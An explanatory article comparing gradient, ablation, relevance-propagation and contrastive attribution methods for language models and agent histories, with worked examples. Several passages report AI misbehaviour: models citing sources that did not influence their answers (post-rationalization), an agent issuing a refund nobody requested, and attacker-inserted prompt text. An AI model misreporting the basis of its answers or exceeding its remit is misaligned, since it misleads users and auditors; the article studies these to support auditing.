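# Comparing attribution methods for language models: gradients, ablation and likelihood, from single prompts to agent histories

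## What an attribution score claims

An attribution method scores each part of a language model's input by how much it contributed to something the model produced. The input may be a short prompt with a few documents attached, or the long record that builds up when a model works as an agent, calling software tools and acting on the results over many steps. People use the scores to check where a claim came from or to audit a past action. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call the task context attribution, and they also used their scores to trim long prompts and to find text that an attacker had slipped into the input. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, complain that the word "attribution" is overloaded, since a separate literature uses it for tracing outputs back to training data.

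### From text to a log-probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and it starts processing a text by looking up the embedding of each token. The network's layers combine these vectors to produce one number, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

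Attribution mostly runs this machinery on text that already exists. The output stays fixed, and the analyst computes how probable the model makes it. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the actual earlier tokens in place. Such products shrink quickly, so people add logarithms instead:

log p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

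Here x is the context and the y's are the tokens of the output. In the textbook's illustration, "all" has probability 0.44, and "the" has probability 0.77 when it follows "all". The log-probability of "all the" is therefore −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, which corresponds to a probability of 0.34. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the output is more likely. Long outputs have very negative log-probabilities because they contain many tokens, so attribution relies on the difference between the log-probabilities of the same output under two contexts. A difference of 1 means the output is about 2.7 times as likely under one context as under the other.

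A forward pass runs the network from tokens to probabilities. A backward pass starts from a single number computed from the output, such as the log-probability of a chosen text, and applies the chain rule back through the layers. The result is a gradient, which measures how fast that number would change with a tiny change in each quantity in the network. Attribution keeps the model's weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.

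Models process conversations the same way. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes how software converts a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into one sequence of tokens, with control tokens to mark the structure. The format is a convention that can differ even between models built on the same base. One such model puts a pair of markers around each user message, while another labels every speaker. A final marker often opens the assistant's reply, and without it a model may continue the user's message. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, goes first. At an agent's twentieth step, the input sequence may therefore contain everything it wrote in the previous nineteen, along with the customer's words and the tool results.

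### Units and targets

A unit is a piece of context that receives a score, and the target is the part of the output, or the action, that the scores should explain. A unit can be a token, a sentence or a whole message. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly score sentences. Work on agents tends to start from messages, because an auditor wants to know which event in the agent history to look at, but papers divide the history differently. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five types of component: user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines each tool call with its result, treating the two as one interaction with the environment. Its scores therefore can't separate the influence of the agent's request from that of the tool's response.

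*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) adds a distinction based on the origin of each message. System and user messages come from outside the model, the model writes the assistant messages, and tool results are a separate case because an external program produces them at the model's request.

A message-level score also depends on how the scores inside the message are combined. Tang and colleagues give a message the score of its strongest sentence. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) sums the scores of a message's tokens and divides by the square root of their number, so a long message gains from its length, but less than it would from a plain sum. The two rules can rank the same messages differently. Suppose one message has a single piece scoring 3 and another has nine pieces scoring 2 each. Taking the maximum ranks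 the short message first, 3 to 2, while the square-root rule ranks the long one first, 6 to 3.

The target, which must be specified with the same care, can be a whole response, a single statement within it, or a tool call. Different parts of one tool call may also have different sources. In a flight-booking example from Liu and colleagues, the decision to cancel traces back to the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number in the same call comes from the customer's original request.

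Once the units and target are chosen, an attribution method is a function that takes a unit, the target and the history and returns a number. Chen and colleagues use this definition, with larger numbers for stronger estimated contributions, and treat the resulting ranking as the method's output. The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and most of the confusion about attribution comes from this omission.

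### Influence, support and plausibility

Someone who says an answer came from a particular passage may mean that the passage influenced the model, so the answer would have been less likely if the passage had been absent or different. They may mean that the passage supports the answer, so a person who read the passage would be justified in believing the answer. Or they may only mean that the passage makes a convincing explanation. A passage can have any of these properties without the others.

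Worledge and colleagues call influence contributive attribution and support corroborative attribution. They had training data in mind for the contributive kind, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both terms to the context. In their example, a model misreads a fact in its input and writes something false. Nothing in the input supports the false statement, but a search for influence should return the misread fact, which is what someone trying to correct the error needs. Support is a relation between two texts, so one can check it without knowing which model wrote the statement, whereas influence always concerns a particular model.

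A citation can also be correct when the cited document had no effect on the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have known the answer from training and attached the document afterwards because it agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had used the document. The paper therefore counts a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

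To look for the habit, they planted words from a model's answer in another document and ran the model again to see whether the citation would move. They reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but this was a raw rate, with no comparison run in which nothing was planted. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with that control on a much smaller model of 7 billion parameters. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of the model's own sentence, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

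In the main test, the citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Removing the planted words reduced the rate to zero, so the planting accounts for all of it. The experiment shows that a citation marker is weak evidence of where an answer came from. It doesn't identify the actual source, since the model could have taken Ledger's name from the article or from its training.

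For actions, support means something like justification. Qian and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that receives a question about a delayed shipment and issues a refund that nobody requested. Their analysis traces the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. The memory influenced the action but does not justify it, so an auditor who looked only for a justifying text would miss it.

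Plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure and the most misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They treat a heat-map over the input, the usual display of attribution scores, as a set of claims about which parts mattered to the model's decision, which can be false even when they look sensible. In one of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its answers. Their worst case is a judge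 who relies on a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. This includes labels that people provide, because labellers mark what the model should have used. The agent benchmarks of 2026 do not meet this demanding standard. People or other language models read a recorded history and mark the message an action came from, and a method scores well if it ranks that message highly. Liu and colleagues state that their labels describe the basis of an action as it appears in the record, not its causes inside the model.

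A case from Tang and colleagues shows the difference. An airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The claim rests on the agent's earlier finding that the customer was eligible, which in turn rests on the customer's stated health reason and an insurance field in a much earlier tool result. Ordinary single-pass attribution gave its top score to the message just before the claim, which confirmed that the booking had been cancelled. Tang and colleagues count this as a failure because the confirmation can neither support nor refute anything about insurance. Their objection is about support, but the confirmation may well have made the sentence more likely, if only by turning the conversation to money.

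From here on, faithfulness means the match between scores and influence, with no requirement of support. Most attribution methods try to measure influence, and they fall into three families. Gradient methods, and related methods that use other internal signals, measure saliency, which is how sensitive the target's score is to a tiny change in each unit's embeddings. Ablation methods remove or replace units and measure how much the target's log-probability changes. Likelihood methods reveal the history step by step and credit each unit with its prefix gain, the change in the target's log-probability when that unit is added to the ones before it. Companies often offer their models only through an interface that exposes no internals, so an analyst may compute the scores on a smaller open model, called a proxy model. The scores are then claims about the proxy, and someone has to show that they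 also hold for the original model.

### A refund with two copies of one reason

A small example makes it possible to compare the families by hand. A customer of an airline has cancelled a flight and wants the money back. Three messages in the agent history bear on the request:

- P is the policy, which allows refunds on insured bookings.
- T is a tool result stating that this booking is insured.
- S is a later message in which the agent sums up the case and restates what T contains.

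The agent then calls the refund tool, and that call is the target. The table gives the call's log-probability for every combination of the three messages, with the rest of the history in place. The numbers are invented.

| Messages present | Log-probability of the refund | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −9 | 0.01% |
| P | −7 | 0.09% |
| T | −4 | 1.8% |
| S | −4 | 1.8% |
| T and S | −4 | 1.8% |
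| P and T | −2 | 13.5% |
| P and S | −2 | 13.5% |
| P, T and S | −2 | 13.5% |

P adds 2 whatever else is present. T and S each add 5 alone, and together they still add 5, because the second copy of a fact adds no information. A real model would be less regular. For example, a policy on insured bookings should count for more once a message establishes that the booking is insured. The overlap between T and S is realistic, though, because agents often restate tool results.

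P clearly gets 2. The full context raises the log-probability by 7, which leaves 5 for T and S, but a single number per message does not describe these two well. Jacovi and Goldberg point out, without endorsing it, the assumption behind heat-maps that the parts of the input contribute independently. T and S do not contribute independently in the table. Giving them 5 each correctly describes the effect of either message alone, but with P's 2 the total is 12, which would put the full context at +3, and a log-probability cannot be positive. Giving them 2.5 each yields the right total but predicts −6.5 for T alone, where the table has −4.

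One could also give all the credit to T, because the fact entered the history there, or all of it to S, because S is the agent's latest statement of the case. We can't tell from the table how to divide the credit, because every row that includes S keeps its recorded wording, even the rows without T. The agent presumably would never have written S if the tool had returned something else.

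## Choosing which part of the output to explain

The refund example gave the whole tool call a single log-probability, although the parts of a call can have different sources. Suppose an agent cancels a flight by writing `cancel(booking="X7")`, and four earlier messages could have influenced it:

- the airline's policy, which allows cancellations within a day of purchase
- the customer's first message, the only one that mentions X7
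- an unrelated tool call from earlier in the history, `search(city="Oslo")`
- the customer's confirmation that the agent should go ahead

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the log-probability of each piece of the call falls when an analyst removes only one message. Each piece counts as one token.

| Piece of the call | Policy | First message | Oslo search | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
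| `cancel` | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| `(booking=` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `"` | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| `X7` | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| `")` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average per token | 0.3 | 1.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Every row uses leave-one-out, so the rows differ only in their target. With `cancel` as the target, the confirmation ranks first and the policy second, which explains why the agent cancelled anything. With `X7` as the target, the first message gets all the credit, which explains why the agent cancelled this booking and not another. With the sum as the target, the first message ranks first because the argument depends heavily on it. The Oslo search also ranks above the policy, but only because the model had seen a double quotation mark in the earlier call.

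### Single tokens, sums and averages

The narrowest target is one token. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines web agents that name page elements that do not exist. It measures at the position where the element's name begins, which isolates the point where the mistake occurs. In the failed trials, the model's later layers settle at that position on labels such as "Search" or "Enter", which are plausible for a website but absent from the current page.

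An analyst who targets one token still has to choose between its logit and its log-probability. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If removing a message lowers every logit by 2, the target's logit falls by 2 while its probability stays the same, so a raw logit would credit the message with an effect that never reached the output. The log-probability avoids this because it subtracts a term that covers the whole vocabulary:

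log p(y) = ℓ(y) − log Σᵥ exp ℓ(v)

Here ℓ(y) is the logit of the target token, and v runs over all tokens in the vocabulary.

Summing log-probabilities extends the target to a whole response or action, and Qian and colleagues score agent actions this way. The sum weights all tokens equally, regardless of meaning, so formatting that the model picks up from its context can distort the attribution, as with the quotation mark in the table. Fixed syntax doesn't distort it, because a token that is equally likely with and without a message drops out of the difference.

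Dividing the sum by the number of tokens doesn't help with this. The target is the same text in both contexts, so the division shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, as the last two rows of the table show. Averaging matters when comparing scores across actions or applying one cut-off to all of them, because a long response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can shift. But averaging can also hide a strong effect on a single token. Removing the first message lowers the log-probability of `X7` by 6, which averages to 1.2 over five tokens but only 0.12 over fifty.

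Research on a different problem partly shows how much formatting matters in real tool calls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probability of a tool call predicts that the call is correct. Across eight models, the average token in a call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to ordinary questions. A call's log-probability therefore depends mostly on a few uncertain tokens, and some of those may be formatting. In one example, a model wrongly added `year=1882` to a request about a Rodin sculpture. The uncertain tokens included both `year` and `=["`, and the main alternative to `=["` was the same text with a single quotation mark.

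Ye and colleagues then restricted the score to tokens that decide whether to call a function, which function, which parameters and values, and how many of each. They left out required syntax and forced completions, such as the "cul", "pt" and "ure" that finish a name beginning with "s". For one model, their rules kept 54% of the tokens. Restricting the sum made it a better-calibrated estimate of the chance that a call was correct, reducing the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. It did not make the sum significantly better at separating correct calls from incorrect ones.

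These results concern confidence in a call and don't establish that the restriction would improve a ranking of messages. Trying it takes almost no extra compute, though, because a forward pass already produces a log-probability for every token in the target. An analyst can store these separately and add up only the ones relevant to the question.

### One wording among many

The log-probability of a recorded call covers only that exact string. An agent could perform the same cancellation with single quotation marks, an extra space or, in a longer call, the arguments in another order. The probability of the action is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that perform it.

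Suppose the model gives the recorded string, `cancel(booking="X7")`, a probability of 0.45, and gives the same call written with single quotes 0.45 as well. Removing the Oslo search changes these to 0.10 and 0.80. The log-probability of the recorded string falls by 1.5, from −0.8 to −2.3, but the probability of cancelling booking X7 stays at 0.90. Attributing the recorded string's log-probability to parts of the input would therefore give the search a substantial score even though it had no effect on what the agent did.

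Software can recognize many tool calls as equivalent even when they are written differently. Ye and colleagues sampled ten outputs per request, parsed them, and counted two calls as the same if they had the same structure, regardless of argument order. An analyst could similarly estimate how often the model takes an action with and without a given message, although ten samples are too few to detect small changes. Free text is harder to match this way because an agent can tell a customer that a flight is cancelled in more ways than anyone can list.

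Qian and colleagues suggest two substitutes for cases where the intent matters more than the wording: the similarity between embeddings of the context and the action, and a trained reward model that rates how appropriate the action is given the history. They leave both to future work. Both would also change what the score measures. Embedding similarity can be high even when the agent ignored the context. A reward model measures something close to justification, so it could give a low score to the stored memory that caused the unrequested refund.

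### Contrasting the output with an alternative

Another approach keeps the exact tokens but narrows the question. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model produced one token instead of another. The target becomes the difference between two logits at the same position:

Δℓ = ℓ(actual token) − ℓ(alternative token)

The two log-probabilities share the same vocabulary-wide term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so Δℓ is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. With ablation, a unit's contrastive score is its effect on the actual token's logit minus its effect on the alternative's, so a unit that raises both logits equally scores zero.

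Yin and Neubig illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary gradient method gives its highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. "From" matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. The important word is "dog" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

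They tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A rule identified the word that determines the correct form, here "teenagers", which a good explanation should rank highly. Contrastive scores generally ranked this word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was further from the prediction. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. But the rules identify what a competent reader would use, so the test is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

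In a second experiment, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Accuracy was 64.0% and 63.1% with the ordinary versions of two methods, and 65.6% and 64.6% with the contrastive versions. These gains are small, and a task that asks students to choose between two words favours contrastive explanations, which explain that same choice.

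A single-token contrast is easy to set up where two actions first differ. In the cancellation, one can compare `X7` with the number of the customer's other booking. The earlier quotation mark is not part of the contrast because both calls contain it. When two actions differ throughout, Liu and colleagues describe the recorded action and an alternative in words, label them A and B, and use the difference between the two labels' logits. They repeat this with the labels swapped and average the results. This reduces a comparison of whole actions to one token, but the target is then the model's preference between two descriptions, which may differ from its tendency to write the call.

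### Contrasts on real failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested how well the approach works on ordinary benchmarks. They collected failures by small Qwen3 models and asked in each case why the model ranked a wrong token above a right one.

The study defined the wrong token as the earliest one at which the output left a correct path. Four large language models each proposed a position, and human reviewers checked the cases where at least two agreed. On three of the four benchmarks, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, and reviewers approved 86% to 97% of the agreed positions. These figures exclude the agent benchmark, where the first error is probably hardest to find.

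To find the right token, Tan and colleagues searched the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that position, then those of a larger model from the same family. If neither search worked, they chose a token by hand. The token also had to pass a strict recovery test, which checked that substituting it for the wrong token returned the output to a correct path. They required a logit difference above 1 so that the model clearly favoured the wrong token and the gap exceeded the shifts of up to about 0.5 that lower numerical precision can cause.

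| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Clean cases | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |
| GAIA2 | agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |

Most failures never reached the attribution stage. On GAIA2, 68% of the failures had no suitable alternative token, and another 12% were runs that never stopped generating. This is partly because the recovery test is strict, and a weak model can fail it even with the right token in place by making another mistake later. It is probably also because a bad action in an agent task can follow from a plan spread over many sentences, with no single token to replace.

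For the clean cases, Tan and colleagues computed signed scores with AttnLRP, a method that works backwards from the logit difference. Positive scores mark input tokens that favoured the wrong output, and negative scores mark those that favoured the alternative. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative score. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its score was clearly negative. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant words.

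The input scores alone showed such a pattern in most of the clean cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2, but they did worse on MATH. In one failure, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the 20th power. It correctly wrote 1.4, then wrote 0 where the next digit should be 1. No word in the prompt contains that digit, so ranking the input tokens does little to explain the mistake. An appendix covers 57 clean cases from the three benchmarks with short prompts, and in 23 of them the input scores didn't help explain the error. Tan and colleagues explained some of these by tracing the scores through the model's layers, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained.

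"Revealed" here means that people looked at a heat-map and saw a reason for the failure. Before discussing their categories, the two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of MATH and 47% of EvalPlus. After discussion they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases, and again there are no figures for GAIA2. A masking test supports the scores more firmly, since hiding about two of the top-ranked tokens usually changed the model's preferred output. For agents, the bigger problem is the low yield, because even if all the clean GAIA2 cases had been informative, the approach would have explained only 17% of the sampled failures.

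A fixed pair of tokens is also useful for comparing models. Tan and colleagues tested two larger models on the IFEval prompts that the smallest model had failed. The larger models mostly assigned the right token a higher probability than the wrong one, and the scores of the instruction words also shifted towards the right token. They found similar shifts during another model's training. They acknowledge that a token-level contrast cannot capture failures that build up over several steps, and propose contrasting phrases or whole steps in future work. Limited computing resources also restricted them to models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer.

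### Whether a contrast assumes its answer

One objection is that the analyst influences the explanation by choosing the alternative. In the "barking" example, choosing "crying" highlights "dog", while choosing "walking" highlights "stop". Someone who wanted to blame a particular message could look for an alternative that gives it a high score.

The usual reply is that every explanation has an alternative in view, stated or not. For log-probabilities one can show this directly. Differentiating the formula for log p(y) gives

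∇ log p(y) = Σᵥ p(v) · ∇(ℓ(y) − ℓ(v))

The gradient of a log-probability is therefore an average of contrasts with every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one. An analyst who doesn't name an alternative gets this average. For the quotation mark in the cancellation, it may consist almost entirely of the contrast with the other quotation mark, which no auditor would have asked about.

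*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found that naming the alternative often makes little difference when there are few to choose from. On sentiment tasks with two labels, contrastive and ordinary explanations were almost identical, probably because the only alternative was already implicit. With five medical occupations, the two kinds of explanation correlated at around 0.9 for one type of model, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, and as low as 0.38 for a third type. They diverged more when the model was uncertain between two labels, especially for the first type. Eberle and colleagues expect contrasts to matter more for models that generate text. By the same reasoning, a contrast may add little when explaining an agent's choice among three or four tools, and much more when explaining an open-ended tool argument or a message to a customer.

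The reply is sound, but the analyst can still choose the alternative token. Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs of tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same. They regard this as stable, but a quarter of the list changed, which could matter to an auditor who reads only the top few entries. It is safer to choose the alternative by a rule before computing any scores, and to report it with the scores.

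A contrast can also give a surprising result. Suppose an auditor compares `cancel` with asking the customer to confirm. The customer's confirmation message will score close to zero if the agent would have cancelled without it, even though the message seems certain to rank first.

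## Gradients, relevance propagation and attention

After choosing a target, an analyst can compute attribution scores from the model's internal quantities without removing any of the history. Gradients need a forward and a backward pass over the recorded text, while attention weights need only the forward pass. If the model is closed, the analyst has to compute both on a proxy model. In the formulas below, F is the target's score, which may be a log-probability, a logit or a contrast between two tokens.

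### Scores from the gradient

Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ has one entry for each of them. Saliency reduces the gradient to its size:

saliency(i) = ‖∂F/∂xᵢ‖

The bars denote either the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries or its Euclidean length. Saliency is never negative, so it cannot distinguish tokens that favoured the output from tokens that counted against it.

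Input times gradient keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results:

score(i) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

This estimates how far F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays the same as at the actual input. The estimate is exact for a linear function, but a language model is far from linear.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with an average slope along a path. The analyst first picks a baseline x′, an input that is supposed to carry no information, such as zero vectors or the embeddings of a padding token. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and all tokens move along it at the same pace:

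IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At α = 0 the input is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the actual text. In practice, software computes the gradient at a few dozen values of α and averages the results. Unlike the scores from saliency and input times gradient, these token scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the actual text and its output on the baseline.

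### Saturation

The refund example shows why the average slope can be very different from the slope at the end. Messages are either present or absent, and a gradient needs values in between, so let p, t and s each run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This formula reproduces every row of the refund table:

v = −9 + 2p + 5(1 − (1 − t)(1 − s))

The slope is 2 for P, 5(1 − s) for T and 5(1 − t) for S. With all three messages present, the slopes are 2, 0 and 0. Input times gradient gives the same numbers because every input equals 1. A reader would conclude from these scores that only the policy mattered, although the insurance fact accounts for 5 of the 7 points the context adds.

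The cause is saturation. When S is fully present, slightly weakening T changes nothing, and vice versa. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the gradient over copies of the input with small random changes. This reduces noise, but in this example the average for T and S would stay near zero because the altered copies stay close to the full context.

Integrated gradients starts far enough from the input to include nonzero slopes for T and S. Along the path p = t = s = α, both slopes are 5(1 − α), which averages 2.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The scores for P, T and S are therefore 2, 2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 7.

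The even split of 2.5 points each depends on the choice of path and baseline. A path that added all of T before any of S would give T all 5 points and S none. A baseline that already contained S would give both zero, because it would already include the fact.

The softmax at the output causes another kind of saturation. The gradient of log p(y) is a weighted average of the contrasts between y and each token in the vocabulary. The contrast of y with itself is zero, and the weights on all the other tokens add up to only 1 − p(y). Ye and colleagues found an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls. At that probability, the gradient is 3% of the average contrast between y and the alternatives.

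If the target is a single token, this shrinks every message's score by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. If the target is a sum over several tokens, the gradient mostly reflects the tokens the model was unsure about. Suppose `X7` in the cancellation has a probability of 0.999 and the quotation mark before it has a probability of 0.45. Their gradients are multiplied by 0.001 and 0.55, so the quotation mark may well dominate the total, even though removing the customer's first message would lower the log-probability of `X7` by 6.

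In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by explaining logits. They note that this gives no credit to a part of the input that helped the target only by lowering the logits of competing tokens. Contrasting the target with a competitor the analyst picks recovers that credit, but only for that competitor.

They also tested the gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors and measured how much of the correct next token's probability remained, then repeated the test with only the highest-ranked tokens left in. The table shows the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, and higher scores are better.

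| Method | Factual sentences | Questions on a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

The plain gradient did worse than random on two of the three tasks. Integrated gradients did much better, but the test inserts zero vectors, which favors a method that often uses them as its baseline.

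### From token scores to message scores

All of these methods score tokens, but an auditor usually wants to rank messages. Adding up the scores of each message's tokens favours long messages. Suppose a tool result has 2,000 tokens with a saliency of 0.01 each, and the customer's confirmation has ten tokens with a saliency of 0.5 each. The sums are 20 and 5, so the tool result ranks first even though none of its tokens matters much.

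Averaging reverses the order, to 0.01 against 0.5, but it can hide a single high-scoring token. If one of the 2,000 tokens were a booking number with a saliency of 6, the average for the tool result would rise only to 0.013. A "thank you" whose two tokens scored 0.05 each would still rank above it. Taking the highest token score would find the booking number. However, a long message is more likely to contain an outlier, and averaging the top few token scores reduces the outlier's effect.

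Signed scores behave differently because their random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues divide the sum by this square root, which makes sense for signed scores because it puts the noise in short and long messages on the same scale. The division doesn't fully correct for length in saliency scores, because they don't cancel. If two messages have equally unimportant tokens and one is 200 times as long, the longer one would still score about 14 times as high after the division.

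For integrated gradients, the sum over T's tokens is T's share of the difference in output between the baseline and the full context. An average would lose this meaning, so the analyst has to weigh the sum's interpretability against its length bias.

Another choice is whether to include special tokens. Tan and colleagues left them out when they scaled their scores, because tokens such as the start-of-text marker often receive very large scores that have little to do with content. In a chat format, every message has such tokens. Including them in an average would distort the scores of short messages most, because they make up a larger share of those messages.

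### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's score at the output, splits it among the numbers in the layer below, splits each share again, and continues down to the embeddings. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), the method comes from image classification, where it scored single pixels, and is designed to keep the total the same from layer to layer. That paper was an early application of LRP to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It ranked internal components and stopped before reaching the input.

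In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢWᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖWₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here W holds the layer's weights, Rⱼ is the relevance of output j, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If an output with a relevance of 4 received 6 from one input and 2 from another, the inputs get relevances of 3 and 1. In a network made only of linear layers, each input's relevance equals the effect of removing it.

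Transformers contain two kinds of layer where proportional division doesn't work, and attention is one of them. At each position, an attention head uses a softmax to compute weights for that position and every earlier one. It also computes a vector, called a value, from the hidden state at each of these positions, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Both the weights and the values depend on the text, so the output is a sum of products in which the input affects both factors. Dividing in proportion to contribution doesn't determine how much of each product to assign to the weight and how much to the value.

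CP-LRP, a variant from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights, and propagates the weights' half back through the softmax. An instruction such as "use only the second document" may work mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, and a method that holds the weights fixed misses that effect.

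Normalization layers are the other problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), as does (6, 8). Because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the output, input times gradient always sums to zero across such a layer. For the output 0.6, the inputs 3 and 4 get 0.384 and −0.384. LRP treats the divisor as a constant 5, so it assigns the full 0.6 to the input 3.

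Models usually apply a final normalization just before computing the logits, so ordinary input times gradient scores stop adding up to the target logit at the first step of the backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues measured the normalized gap between the sum of the scores and the target logit. For input times gradient it was 1.01, about the value expected if the scores summed to zero.

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), an analyst can implement relevance propagation by changing how the backward pass treats products, normalization and activation functions. The linear layers stay the same, and the analyst doesn't have to program the division of relevance layer by layer. For a product ab, input times gradient assigns ab to each factor, or 2ab in total, so the modified pass halves the derivative. It treats the divisor in a normalization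 layer as a constant, and it replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of output to input. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already input times gradient. After one modified backward pass, a token's relevance is its embedding times the modified gradient, the same form that *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses for forecasting models.

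### How far to trust the relevance scores

LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as an example. If LRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, the three numbers score 6, 6 and 12 when the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in both cases.

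The same thing happens in the refund example. The insurance term 5(1 − (1 − t)(1 − s)) equals 5t + 5s − 5ts. If a network computes the second form, LRP assigns T and S 5 points each from the separate terms and −2.5 each from the product, for a total of 2.5 each. If it computes the first form, the product is zero at the full context, so LRP assigns all 5 points to the constant and none to T or S. Whether LRP suffers from saturation therefore depends on which form the network computes, and an analyst can't easily tell which one a trained model has learned.

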